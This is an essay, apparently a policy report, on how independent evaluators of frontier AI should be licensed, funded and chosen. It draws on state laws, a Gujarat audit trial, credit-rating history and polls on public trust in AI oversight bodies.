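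Illinois did the opposite, making the audit compulsory and omitting the designation body. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws on frontier developers. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its internal controls. The state's Attorney General and its emergency-management agency can obtain the report, while the public gets a high-level summary. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

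Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. The developer still chooses and hires the auditor, so "financially independent" cannot mean that the auditor takes no money from the developer. No state body approves auditors in advance, so developers are the first to interpret the term, though the Attorney General or a court may interpret it later. The audit report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The audit concerns compliance, so an auditor could do it properly without testing a model's capabilities.

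The federal proposals would combine licensing with compulsory evaluation, which none of the three state laws does. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI would set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, license IVOs and discipline those that broke the rules. Developers would have to give IVOs prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity would protect them from developers angry about an unfavourable report, but also from people harmed by a careless one.

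Neither federal measure had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Both proposals would place licensing inside the Commerce Department, so the officials who restrained CAISI could also pressure private evaluators, for example by delaying a renewal or writing the qualifications to suit a favoured firm. An IVO whose income depends on a federal licence might avoid findings that embarrass the administration. Fixed licence terms, published reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would make such pressure harder to hide.

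### Must the designation body be part of the government?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that designates evaluators need not be governmental. They point to ABET, an American non-profit that accredits university programmes in engineering, computing and science. ABET publishes its criteria, uses expert reviewers, reassesses programmes periodically and hears appeals. They suggest that a non-governmental body could avoid political shifts, funding restrictions and the salary caps that make it hard for governments to hire technical staff. CAISI's experience supports the concern about political shifts.

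The comparison with ABET has limits. Universities seek ABET accreditation partly because state licensing boards for engineers recognise it, so the private decision has public backing. A private designation body for AI would need similar recognition from a legislature, a court or large customers before its approval meant much. Someone would also have to choose its board. If evaluators and developers held most of the seats, the small circle of experts that Kalkar and colleagues worry about elsewhere in their paper would decide who could join that circle.

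Kalkar and colleagues' rule that a designation body should run no evaluations applies to a body of any legal form. The draft Great American AI Act breaks this rule because it would have CAISI both test models and license other testers. If an IVO reached a different conclusion from CAISI about the same model, CAISI would have to judge the quality of work that contradicted its own. It might also be slow to criticise an IVO that had used CAISI's methods.

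A practical objection to strict separation is that people who never test models may be poor judges of testing. Critics of the first SB 813 draft raised this problem about the Attorney General. Kalkar and colleagues propose that separate research or measurement institutes check whether test methods work, so that the designation body can rely on the institutes' evidence. Under that arrangement, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, could validate methods while another body issued the licences. The designation body would still need some staff able to follow a test in detail, or it could do little more than check paperwork.

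Kalkar and colleagues also warn against designating too much too soon, since no accepted qualification for AI evaluators exists yet. They would start with what an authority can already check, such as expertise and written quality controls, and add approved methods as they emerge. Each designation would cover a category of work, so an IVO that is good at assessing classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to assess hacking tools. The system would take longer to build, but an official label would be less likely to give readers more confidence than the science supports.

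### A single self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Another proposal would put one industry-funded body in charge instead of several competing IVOs. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices US securities brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

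An AI version would make membership a condition of releasing a frontier model. The body would write testing rules, examine developers with its own staff or hired evaluators, and answer to a federal agency. The body could pay competitive salaries, update its rules faster than Congress can legislate, and keep working when politicians cut budgets. Because membership would be compulsory, the developers with the most to hide could not stay out, as they can under the California law.

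Capture is a more serious danger in AI than among brokers. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so most of them contribute little to its budget. A handful of companies develop frontier models, and each would probably supply a large share of an AI regulator's money and expertise. They could also shape which risks it examined. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as one that killed at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage. Even an honest regulator built around that threshold could ignore most of the harm that AI does.

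Defenders of the model can reply that FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones and that the SEC can reject FINRA's rules. An AI body could copy both features and make its fees compulsory, so that developers could not punish it by refusing to pay. These measures would limit the industry's direct control, but they would do less to limit its influence through expertise. Public members who rely on developers to explain the technology may come to accept developers' views of what is dangerous.

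A single regulator would also reduce the danger that evaluators compete to be lenient. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted a "race to the bottom" among private certifiers seeking clients, with loss of designation as the only penalty. Ball acknowledged the risk and included safeguards against it, but he regarded competition between private bodies as essential because it lets them try different methods and show which ones work. A single regulator would lose that benefit, and any mistaken rule it made would apply to every developer at once. One compromise would let IVOs compete on methods but have someone other than the developer assign them to cases.

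The body would also find it hard to win trust abroad. A European or Indian official would have little reason to accept a safety finding from an organisation that American developers fund and American officials supervise. The EU AI Office would not need to rely on such findings, because it can demand access to models under EU law. Shared international standards could help. Kalkar and colleagues point to ISO/IEC 42006, which already sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Foreign regulators might also use the body's test data but make their own decisions about safety, which would save developers some duplicated work.

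Finally, the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private organisation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours and wages that bound their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it allowed private boards to propose coal prices because a government commission made the final decision. In 2025, the Court used similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* to uphold a telephone subsidy that a private company helps administer under a federal agency's control.

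FINRA has faced this objection. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect most of FINRA's work. It suggests that a private AI regulator could inspect developers and recommend penalties, but that a government agency should review any order to withdraw a model before the order takes effect. A model already causing harm could continue to do so during the review, so the agency would need its own emergency powers.

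IVOs of the kind California has authorised carry much less constitutional risk because they make no binding decisions. A court may consider an IVO's audit but can reach a different conclusion, and no developer needs an IVO's approval to operate. The first draft of SB 813 carried more risk because a private certificate could have defeated an injured person's claim. Lawmakers who want private findings to have more force could require a public agency to respond to each one within a fixed time and give reasons. The agency would still make the legal decision, but officials could no longer ignore a warning without leaving a record.

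## Does it matter more who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Under the new California and Illinois laws, developers can still choose and pay their evaluators, so a state licence does not stop an evaluator from depending on the company it examines. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's laws about evaluators, sees a possible conflict of interest in such contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If developers' control over hiring and payment makes evaluators lenient, it may matter little whether the evaluators work for a government office, a non-profit or a firm.

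Comparing existing oversight systems does not settle the question, because legal form and payment usually go together. Raji and colleagues surveyed ten kinds of third-party audit, from toy safety to nursing homes. The audited party chose and paid the auditors in the six kinds with private auditors, and the regulator did so in the four with public auditors. Any difference in quality between the two groups could therefore come from the auditors' legal form or from who chose and paid them. Better evidence comes from cases where selection or payment changed but the examiners' legal form did not.

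### How repeat business rewards leniency

An evaluator can have a reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes it. Suppose it makes $40,000 profit on each yearly evaluation, and a satisfied developer will hire it for five more years. An honest but harsh report that loses the client costs it $200,000 in future profit. If a misleadingly mild report has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $1 million in fines and lost business, the expected loss is $100,000. The mild report therefore leaves the evaluator $100,000 better off, on average, than the honest one.

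If a neutral body instead guaranteed the evaluator the same five jobs at a fixed fee, whatever it reported, the evaluator would gain nothing from a mild report and would still risk exposure. Closer checking could also make honest reporting more profitable, even if the developer still chose the evaluator, but in this example the chance of exposure would have to rise above 20 per cent.

A reputation for leniency can also attract new clients. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that drivers choose lenient car inspectors when they can, and that emissions-testing stations lose customers when they fail cars. Stations with more opportunities to sell customers other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded the emissions limits.

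### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

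The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the state pollution regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

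The old system produced very unreliable reports. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particles in chimney smoke exceeded the legal limit, but when the colleges repeated the measurements, 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining.

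Average pollution from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) relative to the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the fall as 28 per cent. The fall came mainly from the dirtiest plants and was clear for water pollution but not for air. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations.

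The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because every plant in the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce one another. Without checks, for example, auditors might have kept the higher pay without reporting more accurately. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began a year later. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

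The auditors were private firms throughout, so their legal form cannot explain the change in results. This is good evidence that incentives can matter more than form when the danger is that auditors will be lenient toward the companies they audit. However, the new system also needed a public authority that could make plants accept the auditors assigned to them.

The same economists tested extra government inspections in a parallel experiment, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Recently retired staff of the regulator carried out the extra inspections, raising the number from about two to four a year per plant. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The economists attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. The experiment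 varied how often inspectors came, not who employed them, so it provides little evidence about legal form, but it suggests that more public inspections are not enough to reduce pollution.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants, which pay a fixed fee. Similarly, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense. In both cases the company pays but cannot shop for a friendlier examiner. The trial did not test this arrangement, but auditors who want repeat business have a reason to please whoever hires them, which suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays.

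### Did payment cause the credit-rating failure?

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans, including risky mortgages, into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if one agency refused to give the top rating of AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The US government had certified the agencies, but that did not stop banks from shopping for ratings. Many top-rated securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

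Credit rating agencies once charged investors rather than bond issuers. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after it began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

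Higher ratings can be just as reliable. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, and interpreted the higher ratings as better informed. One possible reason is that companies share more information with an agency they have hired. Payment therefore probably changed ratings in the 1970s, but researchers disagree about whether it made them less reliable.

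Research on the kind of securities involved in the crisis gives clearer evidence of commercial pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency where the staff who monitored complex loan packages judged them more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

Even so, issuers had been paying for their ratings for more than 30 years before the crash, so payment alone does not explain its timing. Moody's employees testified that the company focused more on revenue and market share after it became publicly traded. If they were right, a change of ownership, which is part of institutional form, worsened an old conflict of interest.

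Going back to charging investors would not guarantee neutral ratings either, because an investor who already owns a bond may want a high rating for it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

### Who could still apply pressure?

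Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Kalkar and colleagues have since designed such a fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to match auditors with developers. The table compares these two proposals with three existing systems.

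| Arrangement | Who pays | Can they refuse to pay? | Who chooses the examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Public companies and securities brokers | No | Companies choose their auditors, whom the PCAOB inspects |
| US drug-review fees | Drug companies | Not if they want a review | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its own reviewers |
| Health Effects Institute | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers | Yes | Committees independent of the funders evaluate projects |
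| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | AI companies | No | An independent committee |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | Yes, by staying out | The clearinghouse |

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned both audit and consulting fees from it. The PCAOB inspects auditors and is funded by compulsory fees from the companies those auditors audit. One study cited by Raji and colleagues found that firms the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than firms it could not, which were mostly abroad. In terms of the numerical example, inspection raises the chance of exposure but doesn't remove the repeat business, because companies still hire and pay their auditors and can threaten to leave. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its members, so it can put pressure on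 the PCAOB itself.

Drug companies have less influence over individual reviews. Since 1992 they have paid fees that help fund the FDA's review of their clinical trials, but a company that dislikes a decision cannot take its drug to another American regulator. The industry has more leverage as a group, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates review deadlines with companies beforehand. A president can also pressure the agency through its leaders.

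The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, is funded by both government and industry, so neither can easily dictate the results, but either could threaten to stop paying. Its research and review committees work independently of the funders and of each other. Because the institute does not decide whether a particular car can go on sale, its sponsors have less at stake in any one study than an AI developer would in an evaluation that could delay a valuable model.

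The fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would collect compulsory fees in advance. IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. A developer could challenge the chosen IVO over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The fund's administrator would pay the IVO as it finished agreed stages of work, without needing to see the findings. A protected reserve would pay for retests that neither the developers nor the original IVO could veto.

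This design would give the administrator, instead of developers, control over repeat business. An IVO that got most of its income from the fund might avoid upsetting the administrator or the officials who approved the fund's budget. Withholding findings from the administrator would reduce the risk, but the administrator could still read whatever the IVO published.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees from companies that opt in. A developer could leave after a harsh audit unless it had committed to stay for several years. The administration could also try to influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredits. According to the proposal, *Trump v. Slaughter* has exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence.

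A private fund would avoid that problem but would depend more on developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would provide the initial money. No official could cut the fund's budget, but developers could stop contributing if its assessors embarrassed them.

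### How far do these findings apply to AI?

An AI evaluator that wants to be hired again has much the same incentive as a Gujarat auditor, but the remedy is harder to copy in AI because the market is so small. The Gujarat trial involved 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas CNBC describes AI developers turning to "a handful of small third-party groups". If only two organisations could test a model for biological risks, a developer could stay on good terms with both. A voluntary fund might not survive one company's departure, because so few developers would be paying in. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may guard their reputations more carefully in a concentrated market, but that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulation.

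Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where auditors need this time. But a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. A fund could assign an evaluator for two or three years and then replace it, without letting the developer decide whether to renew.

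Checking an evaluator's accuracy would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and a bonus for matching a second team's results might reward conformity. A fund could still pay another team to rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model and look for missing or altered records.

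Independent funding would not by itself get evaluators access to models, as METR's experience shows. In principle, a Gujarat plant risked closure if it failed to submit an audit, while a developer in California can decline an IVO without penalty. Accurate findings may also change little if nobody acts on them. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about 10 per cent of the plants, so the plants had reason to take a bad report seriously.

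Removing developers' control over payment also does not protect an evaluator from the government. No developer chose or paid CAISI, yet officials stopped most of its publications. Whoever ran a pooled fund for AI would have similar power over the evaluators it supported, so the fund's legal form would matter. A compulsory fund would need a law requiring developers to provide access as well as money, and a board that no single official could replace.

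## Whom do people trust to oversee AI, and does legal form affect that trust?

Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from pooled fees can make them more accurate, but these measures reassure only people who know about them. Polls show that most Americans want outside oversight of AI, but provide much less evidence about which kind of oversight body they would trust.

### The RAND survey

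In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults and weighted the answers to match the national population. They asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent of respondents chose six or higher, and 48 per cent chose ten.

The next question was whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems. They could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership or a multinational partnership. They could also answer that no oversight was necessary or choose "none of the above", which was the most common single answer. Among those who named an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

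Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as a sign that many people have not yet formed a view, but respondents could equally have chosen it because they distrusted everyone on the list. A new oversight body might win over people with no opinion by building a good record, but it would have a harder time with people who distrust every institution.

The question was also about running AI systems, not checking them. Sargent and colleagues chose this wording because they thought the public would find it easier than an abstract question about governance. But someone could want a partnership to operate advanced AI and a separate organisation to test it. The list also left out non-profit evaluators, so the results don't show how METR's form ranks against UK AISI's.

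The differences between groups are clearer. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each characteristic of respondents related to their odds of choosing an arrangement over "none of the above", holding the other characteristics constant. Each extra point in respondents' rating of the importance of monitoring was associated with about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership, 12 per cent higher odds for the US government and 9 per cent lower odds for private firms, with no clear difference for public-private partnerships. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI leaned toward the US government and private firms.

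Men had about 2.6 times the odds that women did of choosing a public-private partnership, and nearly the same ratio applied to choosing private firms. People in households earning at least $100,000 had almost three times the odds of choosing a partnership as those earning under $25,000. The analysis did not include political party, which matters a good deal in other polls.

### What "independent experts" means in a poll

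Fathom has polled Americans about AI oversight since 2024, and it has a stake in the results as the sponsor of California's SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues for IVOs partly on the ground that the public doubts both government and industry, and Fathom's polls supply the evidence for that doubt. Fathom took some care over balance by working with one Democratic and one Republican pollster on Fathom (2024), a July survey of 1,515 registered voters.

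For Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), pollsters conducted 2,036 interviews between 28 August and 4 September 2025. They asked how much people trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". The shares who trusted each group a lot or some were:

| Group | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts, including those from public-interest groups | 56% |
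| Independent organizations | 54% |
| Non-profit organizations | 51% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% |
| State government agencies | 44% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% |

The report's summary gives trust in "the federal government" as 35 per cent, but that figure is for elected officials. Trust in federal agencies was seven points higher, so some people seem to distinguish between agencies and elected officials. The gap between state and federal agencies was too small to mean much, given a margin of error of about two points. This suggests that people may not trust a state body much more simply because it is not federal.

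Fathom's ranking is weak evidence for any particular legal form. "Non-profit" is a legal category, while "independent" is a judgement about whether anyone controls the group. A pollster who asks about "independent experts" tells respondents that the experts are free of interference, which a real oversight body would have to prove. Those experts could work for a university, a licensed firm or a government laboratory. One Ohio voter in Fathom's focus groups wanted "some administration or independent company that is looking out for our best interest". This voter seemed to care more about whose interests the body served than about whether it was public or private.

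Trust in independent experts differed less by party than trust in federal agencies. Experts were trusted by 59 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans, compared with 40 and 50 per cent for agencies. People who belonged to neither party trusted both least, at 48 per cent for experts and 33 per cent for agencies. An expert body might therefore start with more even support from the two parties than a federal agency, though it could lose that balance if it published something one party disliked.

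A later wave found higher trust in almost every group. Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* (2026), an April press release, put trust in independent experts at 71 per cent, technology companies at 61, federal agencies at 51 and elected officials at 37. Fathom described the trend as strengthening, but the release describes trust "to lead the AI transition", a broader job than setting guardrails, so the change of question may explain some of the increase.

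The same release complicates RAND's finding about multinational partnerships. Fathom found that 83 per cent of respondents supported slowing frontier AI development until people understood the risks better, but support fell sharply when slowing down meant giving up American control over AI decisions to international coordination. RAND's respondents did not have to consider that trade-off when they picked a partnership.

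Fathom also asked about its own proposal. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO framework and 17 per cent a negative one. Few respondents could have known much about IVOs beforehand, since no state had yet passed a law on them, so their answers are mostly reactions to a short description. They might have responded less favourably if the description had mentioned that the developer may choose and pay the IVO, as California's law allows.

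### Government or companies?

Other pollsters have found much more trust in government relative to industry than Fathom did. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey on 10 and 11 June 2026 in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a survey from the same month, when Anthropic and the US government were in dispute over the safety of a new model.

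| Poll | What people judged | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Trust in each to ensure proper guardrails | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% |
| Fathom, 2026 | Trust in each to lead the AI transition | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Choice between government-led and company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom they trust more to determine whether a model is safe | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

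These results are compatible if people's answers depend on the task and the options they are given. Someone may trust companies to know how to build guardrails but object to companies setting their own standards. Fathom let respondents trust everyone or no one, whereas the AI Policy Institute made them choose a side.

Verasight's headline result is that twice as many people trust the government as trust Anthropic, but this omits the largest group, the 56 per cent of adults who said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In the same survey, which sampled more than 1,600 people according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 89 per cent supported independent review of AI systems before deployment. Many respondents evidently wanted a review without having a view on who should do it.

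A poll by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, found majority support for both government regulation of AI and testing by independent experts. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, dates the poll to September 2025 and reports that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests. Support for both roles fits the two-level design behind IVOs. It also fits UK AISI if people would accept government scientists as independent experts, but the poll does not settle whether they would.

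Distrust of developers was much stronger by the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 24 per cent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fathom had reported 61 per cent for technology companies five months earlier. The news about rogue AI agents probably explains part of the gap, and the wording may explain another part, because people can like a company's products but distrust its chief executive.

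In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making developers meet "independent safety standards" even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Quinnipiac's computing and business schools collaborated on the poll, so the university has no obvious stake in one form of oversight. But the question did not specify who would write or check the standards, so supporters of a federal agency, a licensed IVO or a special district could each cite the result.

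### What experts said about licensed evaluators

Experts know more about the options than most of the public, but many also have a stake in the answer. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a joint legislative commission to study IVOs. The General Assembly asked the commission, if it recommended an IVO framework, to examine whether licensing would be feasible and whether a state agency could run the licensing. Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones surveyed experts for the commission.

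According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the results, respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated IVOs working alongside other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. One of Kalkar's co-authors, Gabriella Waters, was the first director of the centre that produced the survey, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*.

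The experts were judging whether IVOs would be useful, not whether they would believe one. An expert could value IVOs for adding staff and skills while doubting a particular IVO that a developer had hired. But their preference for a hybrid suggests that they saw no single form as sufficient.

In a broader survey, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 experts about AI's future. Regulatory capture, in which AI laboratories gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, was among their top concerns. These experts may give more weight to evidence that a public body can resist developers than to its public status.

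### Holding the finding constant

A poll that compares trust in "federal agencies" and "non-profits" cannot isolate the effect of legal form, because each label has other associations. "Federal agency" may suggest political appointees, public money and slowness. If respondents trust federal agencies less, the pollster does not know which of these associations is responsible.

Researchers can separate the effects of legal form, funding and appointment with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent reads about two imaginary evaluators whose features vary at random. One might be a non-profit funded by donors, with a board that appoints its own successors, and the other a state agency funded by compulsory fees, with a head appointed by the governor. Both report the same result about the same model, and the respondent picks the one they find more believable. After thousands of choices, the researchers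 can calculate how much one feature, such as being a state agency rather than a non-profit, changes the chance that people pick an evaluator, averaged over the other features.

For AI oversight, such an experiment should also vary whether the finding suits the evaluator's funder or host. People may care little about legal form when a government institute criticises a government system, because the criticism goes against its host's interest, but they might find the same institute much less believable when it clears the system. An experiment that used only one kind of finding would miss this difference.

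A well-known experiment in medicine tested a related question. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent American doctors short summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention a funder. The 269 doctors who replied could tell strong trials from weak ones.

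The funder's name still changed their opinions. Naming a drug company lowered the odds of greater confidence in the results by 29 per cent compared with naming no funder. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding. Company funding reduced the credibility of rigorous trials as well as weak ones.

This is good evidence that an informed audience can react to who funded a study even when the finding stays the same. It supports the audience-trust part of the suspected trade-off. But the experiment varied the funder, not the legal form of the research group. Doctors are also trained to read trials and know the history of drug-company influence, whereas most people reading a news story about an AI evaluation will not know who paid for it.

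### Do legal protections produce real independence?

Even if the public cannot judge a body's legal form directly, that form might still affect trust indirectly. Legal protection could make the body harder to interfere with, and people could come to trust it because they see it act freely. Studies of regulators and central banks have tested whether legal protection reduces interference, with mixed results.

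Gilardi and Maggetti reported that a comparison of European regulators found almost no link between formal and actual independence. However, Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, used turnover among agency heads as a sign of political interference and found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Turnover is easy to count and compare across countries, and a government that wants to control an agency often begins by replacing its head. But a head who obeys ministers may also keep the job for years, and one who leaves may have had a better offer. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI and Chris Fall's resignation would count equally as departures. Interviews and surveys can detect less visible pressure, although officials may not admit to it.

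Economists have used both approaches on central banks, which set interest rates. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term and dismissal, who decides interest-rate policy, and limits on lending to the government. It also counted how often each country changed its governor. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. A likely reason is that some of these countries' governments ignored the law.

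None of these studies proves that legal protection causes independence. A government that already intends to leave an agency alone may be more willing to sign a strong law, in which case the law would not be the cause of the agency's independence. The economist Adam Posen similarly suggested that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they may secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. Studies could also understate the effect of legal protection, because legislators may write the strongest protections where they most expect interference.

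The ideal test of whether legal form affects trust would compare similar agencies before and after a change in the law, with the timing unrelated to politics. Legislatures rarely change the law under those conditions. Florida rewrote Reedy Creek's charter because of a quarrel with Disney, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the new law from those of the quarrel.

Outsiders can also check a central bank's independence more easily than an AI evaluator's. Everyone can see the inflation rate, which gives them at least a rough check on whether the bank resisted pressure. If an evaluator reports that a model is safe and nothing goes wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator did good work or everyone was lucky.

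### When trust changes and the law does not

Public trust in a body can change a lot while its legal form stays the same. The treaties that protect the European Central Bank from political instructions are among the strongest of their kind, and they did not weaken after the 2008 financial crisis, but trust in the bank fell heavily. By the early 2010s, more people in the euro area distrusted the bank than trusted it, according to the European Commission's regular opinion surveys. People seem to have judged it by the state of the economy and European politics rather than by its charter.

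Americans' trust in government oversight of AI has changed with control of the White House. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, found that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, whereas Republicans had previously been more sceptical. The legal form of federal agencies changed far too little to explain this reversal.

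The partisan gap in confidence in AI itself reversed in much the same way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 per cent. Overall confidence barely changed, so a national average can hide large changes in who trusts what. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

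Trust in health agencies can depend heavily on who runs them. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, asked Americans about President Trump's choices to lead these agencies. Among Republicans, 81 per cent trusted Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to make the right recommendations, compared with 7 per cent of Democrats. Yet Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the agencies themselves, such as the NIH. A poll about an institution may therefore not predict what people will think of it once a controversial director speaks for it.

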